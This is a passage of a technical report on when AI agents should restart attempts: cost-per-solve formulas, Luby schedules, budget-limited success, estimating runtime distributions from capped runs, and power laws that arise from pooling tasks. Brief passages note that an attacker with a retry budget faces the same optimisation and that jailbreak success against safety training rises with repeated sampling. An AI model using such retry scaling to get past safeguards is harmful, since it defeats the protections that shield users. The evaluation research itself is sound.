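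The criterion is easy to misapply to agents. If an agent sometimes never solves a task, its mean runtime is infinite, and any cutoff with F(t) above zero is better than letting attempts run forever. An evaluator who avoids the infinity by using only the successful attempts can miss the benefit of restarts. For Agent A, the right cutoff reduces the cost per solve from $37.75 to $10, but the successful attempts have a mean of $7.75 and a standard deviation of $3.90, which would suggest that restarts help little.

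Even with the best cutoff, the cost of a solve is uncertain, but Pal and Reuveni proved that its standard deviation is at most its mean. If it were larger, the criterion would imply that additional restarts could lower the mean cost, so the cutoff would not be the best. Agent A is close to this limit, with a mean cost of $10 and a standard deviation of $9.49 for $1 attempts.

### Adding a cost for each restart

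Starting an attempt may cost something that F(t) leaves out, such as rebuilding the test machine. If every attempt has a set-up cost s, the expected cost per solve becomes

(E[min(T, t)] + s) / F(t).

A set-up cost of s per attempt adds most to the cost of short cutoffs, because they need the most attempts. Agent A needs an average of ten attempts per solve with a $1 cutoff and 2.5 with a $10 cutoff, so the average cost per solve is $10 + 10s with the $1 cutoff and $22.75 + 2.5s with the $10 cutoff. The $1 cutoff is cheaper if s is below $1.70, and the $10 cutoff is cheaper if s is above that. For example, when s is 50 cents, a solve costs $15 with the $1 cutoff and $24 with the $10 cutoff. When s is $2, it costs $30 and $27.75 respectively.

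With a constant hazard, free restarts do no harm, but restarts with any set-up cost are a pure loss. If the hazard first rises and then falls, the rule for the best cutoff is the same, except that the cost per solve now includes the set-up cost. This raises the cost per solve, so the attempt should continue until the hazard has fallen further. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* derives criteria for the case where each restart takes extra time, using the example of an enzyme that has to rebind to its target molecule. *Efficiency of a Stochastic Search with Punctual and Costly Restarts* treats time and the number of restarts as separate costs and optimises over both.

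Including a minimum set-up time for each attempt also stops the formula from recommending a cutoff of zero, which it otherwise does when the hazard only falls over time. Lorenz and Nickerl met this problem when they fitted smooth curves to the runtimes of a logic solver. For two of the three families of curves, the calculated optimum was either to restart instantly or never to restart, and instant restarts perform badly in practice. They fixed this by shifting the curves so that every run had a minimum length.

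An agent cannot always stop exactly at its cutoff, because a model call may be in progress. This should matter little if the overrun is small. According to *Efficiency of a Stochastic Search with Punctual and Costly Restarts*, when restarts happen almost exactly on schedule, the best achievable completion time increases in proportion to the variance of the restart time. Halving the standard deviation of the restart time therefore reduces this increase to a quarter.

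Lorenz showed that multiplying all runtimes by the same factor multiplies the best cutoff by that factor and does not change whether restarts help. So if token prices and set-up costs both halve, the best cutoff in dollars also halves. If set-up costs fall by less than token prices, the best cutoff allows more tokens than before.

### When the total budget is limited

An evaluator or an attacker often has a fixed retry budget and wants the highest probability of at least one success within it. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the formula for a total budget B and a cutoff c. The budget pays for q full attempts and leaves a remainder r that is smaller than c, so B = qc + r. If the remainder goes to one last, shorter attempt, the probability of success is

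1 − (1 − F(c))^q · (1 − F(r)).

With $20, Agent A succeeds 40 percent of the time with one attempt, 64 percent with two $10 attempts, and 88 percent with twenty $1 attempts. The amount left for the last attempt can matter a lot. Raising the cutoff from $10 to $11 leaves only $9 for the second attempt, too little to reach the solution that costs $10, so the probability of success drops from 64 to 46 percent.

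Set-up costs have a similar effect. If each attempt costs an extra 50 cents, $20 buys thirteen $1 attempts instead of twenty, and the probability of success falls from 88 to 75 percent. Under the $10 policy, it falls from 64 to 46 percent, because the money left after the first attempt no longer covers a second full one.

The cutoff with the lowest expected cost does not always give the highest probability of success. Suppose Agent A finds the $10 solution with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30. A $1 cutoff still costs an average of $10 per solve, and a $10 cutoff now costs $13. But with a $20 budget, two $10 attempts produce a solution 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for twenty $1 attempts. The short attempts have a lower average cost because they sometimes succeed after a dollar or two, but succeeding early has no extra value if all that matters is staying within the budget.

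A fixed cutoff is also no longer optimal. With $12, the best fixed cutoff is $10, which allows one $10 attempt followed by one $2 attempt and gives the modified agent a 73 percent chance of success. Splitting the last $2 into two $1 attempts raises that chance to 76 percent.

The remaining budget also affects whether to abandon an attempt that is already under way. Jain and Vedam compare the chance that the current attempt succeeds within the remaining budget r with F(r), the chance that one fresh attempt does. If the original Agent A has spent $1 without success and has $9 left, continuing has a 33 percent chance of success (0.30/0.90), a single fresh attempt has a 10 percent chance, and nine fresh attempts of $1 each have a 61 percent chance between them. Comparing continuing with a single restart would lead to the wrong choice here, because it leaves out the restarts that could follow.

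Later in the same attempt, continuing becomes the better choice. An Agent A attempt that has used $9 has a 33 percent chance of succeeding in the next dollar, compared with 10 percent for the first dollar of a fresh attempt. Even with an unlimited budget, an attempt that has passed about $6.67 should continue to $10, although a good policy would have abandoned it at $1.

### Why no cutoff is best for every agent

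Agent B solves its task after spending $8 with probability 0.50, and otherwise never solves it. The $1 cutoff that is ideal for Agent A would prevent Agent B from ever succeeding. Jain and Vedam use two simple distributions to prove that every cutoff has this kind of weakness.

Restarting can help or hurt, depending on the runtime distribution. Let c be any cutoff smaller than the budget B, with both measured in whole units such as model calls. If every attempt solves the task after exactly c + 1 units, restarting at c never succeeds, while one uninterrupted attempt always does. If each attempt instead has probability p of solving the task after exactly c units and otherwise never solves it, one uninterrupted attempt succeeds with probability p. When the budget covers q attempts of length c, with q at least 2, restarting raises that probability to 1 − (1 − p)^q. For example, with c = 5, B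 = 20 and p = 0.3, the probability of success is 76 percent with restarts and 30 percent without.

The first distribution shows that no cutoff below the budget is best for all agents, and the second shows that never restarting isn't either. A recommendation to restart after, say, 20 model calls therefore depends on an assumption about how long the agent takes to solve the task. Elapsed time alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart, but warning signs in the run might help.

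An agent's builders could measure its runtimes on many tasks and choose a cutoff from the combined results, but that can fail badly too. Wu and van Beek, in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search*, construct a set of problems in which the first has an early solution at 1 step, the second at 10 steps, the third at 100 steps and so on. The best cutoff for the combined distribution is a single step, which solves the first problem but never solves any of the others.

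### The Luby schedule

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also devised a schedule for the case where we know nothing about the distribution. Its cutoffs, as multiples of a chosen base unit, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

The sequence grows by repeating everything so far and then adding a number twice as large as the current maximum. The seven cutoffs above are therefore followed by the same seven and then an 8. Amato and colleagues describe generating the same sequence by counting upward from 1 and listing all the powers of two that divide each number, starting with 1. For example, 3 contributes only a 1, while 4 contributes 1, 2 and 4.

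The schedule divides its time equally among cutoffs of different lengths. Its first 15 attempts are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 of the 32 units of time. Suppose the best cutoff is close to one of these lengths, and restarting at that cutoff takes W units on average to succeed. By the time the schedule has spent about W units on that length, it has spent a similar amount on each of the others, and there are about log₂ W of them. The expected total time is therefore at most a constant times W log W. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that no schedule designed without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

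A simpler schedule multiplies the cutoff by a fixed factor after each failure. It often works well in practice, but Wu and van Beek proved that it has no comparable guarantee. Suppose each attempt has a 0.50 probability of solving the task after $1 and otherwise never solves it. Restarting at $1 costs an average of $2 per solve. If the cutoff instead doubles after each failure, each further attempt is half as likely to be needed but costs twice as much if it fails, so the expected cost is infinite. The Luby schedule avoids this by repeatedly returning to short attempts.

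Amato and colleagues tested strategies that draw each cutoff at random from a carefully chosen distribution, and these performed about as well as the Luby schedule on robot motion planning. When many machines work on the same problem, each can draw its own cutoffs without tracking a shared position in a sequence.

### The choice of base unit

The Luby guarantee holds for any base unit, but its constant factor can be large. Wu and van Beek calculated running times for six problems of the kind described above, in which the early solution appears with probability 1/8. With a base unit of one step, the Luby schedule took 14.17 times as long as the best cutoff for each problem, and 2.39 times as long as never restarting. After they tuned its parameters, it took 2.51 times as long as the best cutoffs and less than half as long as never restarting.

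With a small budget, the wrong base unit can make success impossible. Suppose Agents A and B each have $20 and follow the Luby schedule with a base unit of $1. The money covers 13 attempts of at most $4 each. Agent A succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent at its best cutoff. Agent B never succeeds, because the first $8 attempt is fifteenth in the schedule and would need a budget of $32. With a base unit of $8, the $20 pays for two attempts of $8 and one of $4. Agent B then succeeds 75 percent of the time, but Agent A succeeds only 27 percent of the time, less than it would without restarts.

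The same thing happened when Jain and Vedam applied Luby schedules to recorded attempts by two models at seven bug fixes in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Each policy was limited to 30 model calls per task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the schedules solved between 46 and 67 percent, depending on their settings, while one uninterrupted 30-call attempt solved 83 percent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an uninterrupted attempt solved 69 percent and the Luby schedules solved nothing, because the model's fastest recorded success took 11 calls and no schedule included an attempt that long. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the expected time to a solution when the schedule can continue indefinitely.

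### A test on program search

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tested the schedule in a setting where its guarantee applies more directly. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in most runs, wrote programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. In each iteration, the model proposed a strategy, turned it into code and received detailed results from the simulator. A restart began a new search with an empty conversation. The researchers collected 52 independent runs of up to 30 iterations each, 730 iterations in all, and defined success as finding a program whose average reward reached a chosen target. For comparison, a simple hand-written program scored 41.0.

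From these runs, they estimated how many iterations a search needs to reach each target. They then calculated the cost of every fixed cutoff with the formula E[min(T, t)]/F(t) and simulated 20,000 Luby campaigns:

| Target reward | Best cutoff | Expected iterations with best cutoff | With Luby, unit 1 | With Luby, unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 17 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
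| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
| 45 | 24 | 40.5 | 101.2 | 68.9 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 214.1 | 110.8 |

With a base unit of five iterations, the Luby schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff. This overhead is modest, given that the best cutoff differs from target to target and took hundreds of iterations to find. A fixed cutoff of 30, which someone might choose to be safe, needed more iterations than the Luby schedule for three of the five targets and slightly fewer for the other two. With a base unit of one, more than half of the searches ended after a single iteration, before they could improve their first program, and the schedule needed up to 2.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff.

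Siboni and colleagues also tested the schedule in a real campaign, with a unit of five and 160 iterations across 15 searches. The best program scored 51.6, compared with 55.5 for the best from all 52 earlier runs. In 14 of the 15 searches, the best program came after the search's first program. In the other search, the first program was the best and scored 50.0, a lucky start of the kind restarts are meant to find. The campaign's result was at the 39th percentile of the simulated results, so the simulation seems realistic.

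The multiples of 1.1 to 1.8 come from a single task and almost entirely from a single model. The runs behind them also stopped at different lengths, and those that stopped early had tended to be doing badly. The estimates for long searches therefore come from better-than-average runs, which probably makes long cutoffs look better than they are. The schedule needed no knowledge of the distribution, but its good results depended on a base unit long enough for a search to make progress. Someone starting on a new task would need at least a rough idea of that length, and with a small budget they would have little chance to correct a bad guess.

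## How can the distribution be estimated from a few capped runs?

The calculations above assume that we know F(t). In practice an evaluator has a few attempts per task, each of which produced a correct result, produced a wrong submission or reached the cap. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers run each task only once. They ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

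Most evaluators have fewer than ten attempts per task, and even ten give only a rough estimate of the success probability. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability runs from 12 to 74 percent.

### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts at a task with a cap of $4, then raises the cap to $10 for five more:

| Cap | How the attempts ended |
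|---|---|
| $4 | Correct at $1; wrong submission at $2; three capped at $4 |
| $10 | Correct at $3, $6 and $8; wrong submission at $7; one capped at $10 |

Counting the capped attempts as failures gives an estimate for F($10) of 4/10, or 40 percent, which is too low because three of those attempts were capped at $4. Discarding the capped attempts gives 4/6, or 67 percent, which is too high because it removes attempts for being slow. If all ten attempts had the same cap, simple counting would be correct for every budget up to that cap, and the only error would be to read the result as the chance of ever succeeding.

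The *Kaplan-Meier* method uses each attempt for as long as it was running. At each time an attempt succeeds, the method estimates the probability of getting past that time without a success, then multiplies these probabilities together. Suppose we treat both the capped attempts and the wrong submissions as censored. At $1, one of ten running attempts succeeds, so the estimated probability of no success by that point is 0.90. At $3, one of eight succeeds, which lowers it to 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79. At $6, one of four succeeds, which lowers it to 0.59, and at $8, one of two succeeds, which lowers it to 0.30. The estimate of F($10) is therefore 70 percent, even higher than the estimate from discarding the capped attempts.

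Our mistake was to treat wrong submissions as censored. Kaplan-Meier in effect redistributes the weight of each censored attempt to the attempts still running. This is reasonable for an attempt that hit the $4 cap, since with more money it might have gone on like the others. But an attempt that submitted a wrong answer at $2 was over. A wrong submission is a *competing event*, an ending that rules out the one we are interested in.

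The *cumulative incidence* of success corrects this. We track S, the probability that an attempt is still running, which falls with every ending of either kind. At each success time we add S, as it stood just before, times the share of running attempts that succeed:

F(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) · dᵢ/nᵢ, over all success times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of attempts that succeed at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still running.

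| Spent | Attempts running | What happens | S just before | F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | One correct | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| $2 | 9 | One wrong | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $3 | 8 | One correct | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $4 | 7 | Three capped | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| $6 | 4 | One correct | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| $7 | 3 | One wrong | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| $8 | 2 | One correct | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| $10 | 1 | One capped | 0.175 | 0.55 |

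By $10, an attempt has a 55 percent chance of having submitted a correct answer, a 27.5 percent chance of having submitted a wrong one and a 17.5 percent chance of being unfinished.

Both methods assume that the cap doesn't depend on how an attempt is going. If the evaluator stops attempts that look stuck, the calculation treats them as if they were as likely to succeed as the attempts that kept running, so its estimate of F(t) is too high. The steel-mill searches described earlier have this problem, because the ones that stopped early tended to be doing badly.

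An attempt can also end before the cap without a submission. In Jain and Vedam's experiments, this happened when the model sent three invalid tool calls in a row. When they allowed 60 calls on four hard tasks, 17 of 20 attempts ended this way. They treat this as a competing event too, because the attempt is over and its unused calls can go to a new one.

Kaplan-Meier curves for agents already exist, but they track time to failure rather than time to success. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials in which an agent had to keep turning down a small reward for 20 steps to earn a larger one. Their hazard is the hazard of giving in, which counts as failure.

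### Borrowing information from other tasks

When each task has only a few attempts, a model trained on many tasks can partly make up for the missing data. *SATzilla* (2011) describes an early method of this kind, which predicts a logic solver's runtime from features of the problem. The method first fits a model as if capped runs had finished at the cap. It then replaces each capped runtime with the model's average for runs that last beyond the cap, refits, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This gives every capped run a finite runtime, which is reasonable for a solver that would eventually finish but not for an agent that may be permanently stuck.

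Jiang and colleagues' CRATER framework treats wrong answers as a competing event. They used 278,700 answers to 2,787 competition mathematics questions, with ten answers per question from each of ten model set-ups. The cap was 4,096 tokens, and 3.4 percent of answers reached it. These are single replies rather than agent runs, but both can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or at the cap.

CRATER has one hazard for finishing correctly and another for finishing wrongly:

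hₖ(s) = s · exp(x·βₖ + αₖₘ(s)).

Here s is the number of tokens as a fraction of the cap, and k is the type of ending. The ten numbers in x summarise the question's text, and βₖ contains their weights. The term αₖₘ(s) is a line with bends, fitted separately for each model set-up m and each type of ending. An answer that hit the cap contributes only the probability of lasting that long. Jiang and colleagues use the two hazards to calculate the chances of a correct, wrong or unfinished answer at any budget up to the cap, with a continuous version of the sum in the table above.

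For all ten set-ups, the hazard of a correct finish rose early and then fell. Some of that fall may come from differences between questions that x does not capture, since runs on easy questions finish first.

Separating failures that reached the cap from wrong answers shows where a higher cap could help. On the 1,387 test questions, Qwen3-14B answered 87 percent correctly and Qwen3.5-9B answered 88 percent. Qwen3-14B reached the cap on only 1 percent of its answers, and nearly all its other failures were wrong answers. Qwen3.5-9B reached the cap on 10 percent and gave wrong answers on 2 percent. A higher cap could therefore raise Qwen3.5-9B's score by up to 10 points, but Qwen3-14B's by at most 1.

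The predictions for repeated attempts needed a correction. At 512 tokens, the pass@k formula with CRATER's single-attempt probabilities gave an average pass@10 of 90 percent, but the measured value was 51 percent. Some of the single-attempt probabilities were wrong, and questions with the same predicted probability differed in difficulty, so failures clustered on the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the predictions and allowed the probability to vary between similar questions, which brought the estimate to 52 percent. Across 60 combinations of budget and k, the average error was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for a constant-hazard version corrected in the same way. At the full cap, however, the constant-hazard version was slightly closer.

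They also used CRATER to choose a model and a token budget for each question. Compared with always using the strongest model, this cut the cost by 53 percent and lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 96.4 percent. The prices were hypothetical and depended on model size. When the base price was the same for every model, the saving shrank to between 6 and 12 percent, and accuracy fell by more than the limit they had set. Most of the choices used the full budget of 4,096 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about choosing cutoffs.

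### A bound set before the attempt

An organisation that runs agents on a stream of tasks may want to know in advance how long each will take. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (*How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, 2026) set an upper bound on the number of steps each task needs to succeed, and aim for a chosen share of these bounds, such as 90 percent, to hold. Their budget limits the average number of steps per task, so they cannot check every bound.

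Their method, PROBE, picks a probability π for each task. With probability π, the agent runs until it succeeds or reaches the bound, and otherwise it skips the task. Each run that reaches the bound without success counts as 1/π misses, to make up for unobserved misses on skipped tasks. If π is 1/4, each observed miss counts as four. For skipped tasks, PROBE uses a model's estimate of the chance of a miss, with a correction that keeps the average right even if the model is wrong. PROBE raises the bounds when this running count of misses is above target and lowers them when it is below.

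On records of coding agents, with an average budget of 15 steps per task and a 90 percent target, the bounds held 89.5 percent of the time and averaged 113 steps. A simpler method with the same weighting gave bounds that held 97 percent of the time but averaged 258 steps. Uncorrected predictions held only 82 percent of the time and averaged 80 steps.

The coding test is weaker evidence about success than it appears, because it measures "time" as the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent solved the task. The theoretical guarantee applies to the average over the stream of tasks, minus an error term, rather than to each task, and it assumes a reliable verifier. If more than 10 percent of the tasks are ones the agent can never solve, no finite bound on time to success can hold for 90 percent of the tasks.

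### Looking for a heavy tail

A quick check for a power-law tail is to plot the probability that a run is still unsolved at t, 1 − F(t), against t on log-log axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential curves downward more and more steeply. A lognormal also curves downward, but so gradually that it can look straight over a wide range.

Measuring the slope by eye or by ordinary line-fitting is risky. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 values from a power law whose tail exponent, as defined in this report, was 1.5. Fitting a line to the logarithm of a histogram gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the bars. Exponents below 1 imply an infinite mean, but the true mean was finite. Fits to the survival curve came much closer, at 1.48 and 1.49.

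They recommend the *Hill estimator*, which gave 1.50. If n runtimes exceed a starting point x_min, the estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min),

with a standard error of about α/√n. To allow for capped attempts, include each one in the sum at the value of the cap, but let n count only the attempts that succeeded.

Suppose five attempts all run past $1. Two succeed, at $2 and $4, and three reach a $10 cap. With x_min at $1, the estimated power-law exponent is 2/8.99 = 0.22, with a standard error of 0.16. Leaving out the capped attempts would give 0.96. Five results are too few to tell whether the capped attempts would eventually have succeeded or were permanently stuck, in which case there is no power law to estimate and F(t) levels off at 0.40.

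The Hill estimator gives an exponent for any data, so Clauset and colleagues add two checks. They first test whether the data are plausible under the fitted power law. They then compare the power law's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data, with that of alternatives such as the lognormal or the Weibull. The Weibull is a family whose hazard rises or falls as a power of time. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) warns that this comparison only identifies the better of two fits, and both may be bad.

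These checks need far more data than agent evaluations usually provide. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applied the plausibility test to binned samples from a lognormal distribution, and the test rejected a power law only when the sample was larger than about 300. Coarser bins required even larger samples. Five attempts per task are far too few, and even ten thousand would not show what happens beyond the cap. Attempts capped at $10 cannot distinguish two agents whose curves are identical up to $10, even if one curve keeps rising slowly after that and the other stays flat.

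### Cutoffs below the cap

Choosing a cutoff below the cap does not require knowing the tail of the runtime distribution. The expected runtime per solve at cutoff t is E[min(T, t)]/F(t), which depends only on the distribution up to t.

Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, in *Impact of censored sampling on the performance of restart strategies*, tested estimates from capped runs using a randomized logic solver on graph-colouring problems. They made 20 runs on each of 50 problems, stopped all the remaining runs once a chosen share had finished, and estimated the runtime distribution. They used this estimate to select one cutoff, then tested it on 50 other problems. As they stopped more runs early, the estimate quickly became inaccurate, especially for runtimes beyond the stopping point. Yet the chosen cutoff performed noticeably worse only when they stopped 80 or 90 percent of the runs. The estimated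 and actual total runtimes differed greatly, but they were lowest at similar cutoffs.

This robustness depended on having 1,000 runs and a solver that often finished early. It would not hold for an agent like Agent B, which never solves its task before $8, because a $5 cap would end every run before it could succeed.

We can sometimes rule out cutoffs above the cap. Raising the cutoff never lowers the average cost of an attempt, and each attempt produces at most one solution. The cost per solve at any cutoff above the cap is therefore at least the average cost of a capped attempt. For Agent A, an attempt with a $20 cap costs $15.10 on average, so no cutoff above $20 can beat the $1 cutoff, which costs $10 per solve. In the ten-attempt example, an attempt with a $10 cap costs about $6 on average, which is less than the lowest estimated cost per solve of $10, so we can't tell from the data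 whether a cutoff above $10 would be better.

Fitting a smooth curve leaves these limits in place and can introduce new errors. Lorenz and Nickerl found that no single type of distribution described all their logic problems. When they used Lorenz's formulas to calculate the best cutoff from a fitted distribution, some cutoffs were too short by several orders of magnitude. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber found that the Kaplan-Meier curve, which assumes no particular shape, worked about as well as their best fitted model. The Kaplan-Meier curve is probably the safer default, or the cumulative incidence curve when attempts can end in a wrong submission.

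### Replaying recorded attempts

An evaluator can estimate how a restart policy would perform by resampling a task's recorded attempts, without running the agent again. Each simulation starts by drawing one attempt at random. If the attempt succeeded before the cutoff, the simulation ends in success. Otherwise, the evaluator subtracts what the attempt used, up to the cutoff, from the budget and draws again from the full set, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The estimate is the average over many simulations. Jain and Vedam simulated 50,000 sequences per task for their Luby schedules. For a fixed cutoff, they could use the exact formula for a limited budget and credit back the unused calls when an attempt ended early.

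For example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved one of their tasks in all five attempts, using between 8 and 16 calls, but only one attempt finished within 10. With a budget of 30 calls and a restart after every 10, the model gets up to three attempts, each with an estimated 20 percent chance of success. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent. Without restarts, the estimate is 100 percent.

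Replay assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent would have behaved the same way under a shorter cutoff. The second assumption may fail if the agent knows its budget and paces itself. Replay also cannot test a cutoff beyond the cap, because the records stop there. Jain and Vedam had to run 20 new attempts with a limit of 60 calls to find out whether more calls would help on four tasks that Luna had never solved within 30. Only one attempt succeeded, at call 17, so the calls beyond 30 produced no successes.

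Another problem is using the same attempts to choose a cutoff and to score it. If a verifier immediately detects wrong submissions, the ten attempts in the example give an estimated cost per solve of $10.00 with a $1 cutoff, $13.50 with $3, $12.80 with $6 and $10.32 with $8. The $1 cutoff looks best because of a single attempt. If that attempt had succeeded at $1.50 instead, the $8 cutoff would have looked best.

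Choosing the cutoff with the lowest estimated cost per solve, out of many, favours cutoffs whose estimates are too low by chance. Suppose the true chance of success within $1 is 4 percent, so a solve with a $1 cutoff costs about $25 on average. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one success within $1, and would then estimate a cost of $10 or less.

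The same thing happened with real agents. Jain and Vedam tried cutoffs from 4 to 30 calls on Luna's 35 attempts at seven tasks. With the best cutoffs, between 16 and 20 calls, Luna solved 85.1 percent in replay, compared with 82.9 percent for one uninterrupted attempt. The whole gain came from one failed attempt at a task that Luna's other four attempts had solved within 9 calls.

They then chose the cutoff using six tasks and scored it on the seventh, repeating this for each task. The average fell to 75.5 percent, well below the result without restarts. Most of the drop came from the task that needed 8 to 16 calls, because the cutoff chosen from the other six was 10. Holding out whole tasks is the right test for a cutoff meant for new tasks, since attempts at the same task share its difficulty. For a cutoff meant for one particular task, the right test is to hold out some of that task's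 attempts.

Five attempts per task were also too few to decide whether to restart an attempt already under way. Jain and Vedam compared continuing with restarting at six points in the run for each task and model. At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these comparisons, but none of the 103 gave a clear answer after correction for the number of comparisons.

### What to record for each attempt

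Many evaluations save only whether each attempt passed, which is not enough for any of these calculations. A useful log has the following entries:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Resource used at the first correct state, at submission and at the end | Gives the runtime and the cost of extra work |
| How the attempt ended: correct, wrong submission, fault, cap or outside interruption | Separates competing events from censoring |
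| The cap, and whether the agent knew it | Sets the range of cutoffs that replay can test |
| Tokens, model calls, dollars and hours | Allows cutoffs in different units |
| Task, model, agent version, provider, prompt and sampling settings | Shows which attempts can be pooled |
| Set-up cost and starting state | Gives the price of a restart and confirms that it was clean |

The log should include every attempt, even those the evaluator interrupted or repeated. Otherwise, the estimate may leave out slow or faulty attempts.

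The first correct state is the hardest entry to obtain because the verifier has to check the work after every action. Jain and Vedam ran these checks in a separate copy of the project, so the agent never saw the results. An evaluator who saves a snapshot after each action can run the checks later.

Each run's record needs a separate field for how the run ended, because length alone can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues could not tell from the records they used whether a 4,096-token answer had finished at exactly that length or been cut off by the cap, so they had to treat all such answers as unfinished.

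## Can differences between tasks be mistaken for heavy tails?

When each task has only a few attempts, evaluators often pool results from many tasks into one curve. The hazard of the pooled curve can fall although no single task's hazard does, as with Hoos and Stützle's logic puzzles, and the curve's tail can even follow a power law. Someone who mistakes the pooled curve for a single task's runtime distribution will expect restarts to help where they make no difference.

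Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on any of 50 easy tasks and a 10 percent chance on any of 50 hard ones. The agent tries every task once, then retries the unsolved ones in further rounds. On average, it solves 30 of the 100 tasks in the first round, 17 of the remaining 70 (24 percent) in the second, and about 10 of the remaining 53 (19 percent) in the third. This success rate, the hazard, falls only because hard tasks make up a growing share of those left.

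### From a mixture to a power law

With only two kinds of task, the hazard levels off at 10 percent, because nearly all the tasks still unsolved after 20 rounds are hard ones. A power law requires ever harder tasks, so that some remain unsolved however many attempts the agent makes.

The *beta distribution* conveniently describes such a supply. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at success probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). The average of p is a/(a + b). A small a puts many tasks close to p = 0, and a small b puts many close to p = 1.

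A task with success probability p is still unsolved after k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over the beta distribution adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has the same form as before, with b + k in place of b:

P(unsolved after k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The ratio also equals a product with one factor for each attempt:

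P(unsolved after k) = b/(a + b) · (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) · … · (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

For large k, this shrinks in proportion to k^(−a), which is a power law with tail exponent a. The pool's hazard at attempt k + 1 is a/(a + b + k), which falls toward zero as k grows, even though each task's own hazard stays at p.

A task with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. The average of 1/p over the beta distribution is

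B(a − 1, b) / B(a, b) = (a + b − 1)/(a − 1)

when a is greater than 1. When a is 1 or less, it is infinite.

The table compares four benchmarks on which an agent solves 20 percent of tasks at the first attempt:

| Success probabilities of the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Mean attempts until solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.20 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 79% | 99.4% | 9 |
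| Beta(0.5, 2) | 20% | 61% | 87% | infinite |
| One fifth equal to 1, the rest equal to 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | infinite |

On a log-log plot, the unsolved share for Beta(0.5, 2) approaches a straight line with a slope of −0.5. That exponent is well within the range that Gomes and colleagues measured for backtracking solvers. They ran each problem thousands of times and plotted it separately, so their heavy tails came from individual problems and not from differences between them. In the Beta example, every task has an exponential tail, and restarting doesn't help on any of them. The mean runtime is infinite only because a few tasks have tiny success probabilities. In a real benchmark with finitely many solvable tasks, the mean would be finite, but the hardest task or two would largely determine it.

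The same argument applies within an attempt, with dollars in place of attempts. Suppose each task has a constant hazard per dollar, and these hazards follow a gamma distribution across tasks with shape a and rate r. The share of tasks still unsolved after spending t dollars is then (r/(r + t))^a, another power law with exponent a.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

Brown and colleagues drew attention to such curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where they gave language models very many attempts at mathematics and coding problems. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. Hughes and colleagues then found the same pattern for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

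Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law conflicts with the formula for pass@k, which implies that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. They plotted each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts separately and found that the failure rate did fall exponentially on each, as it must if attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. The power law appeared only when they averaged across problems.

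They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a if the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, because a problem with a much larger p would probably have been solved by then. With that density, the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−a).

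The exponent therefore depends on the choice of problems as much as on the model. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget. Because there were no very hard prompts to slow the decline, the average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to report striking patterns.

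Evaluators want to predict pass@k at large k from a few attempts per task. They usually fit a straight line to log pass@k against log k and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue that the fitted points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. A power law may also hold only at values of k larger than those measured. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100 percent.

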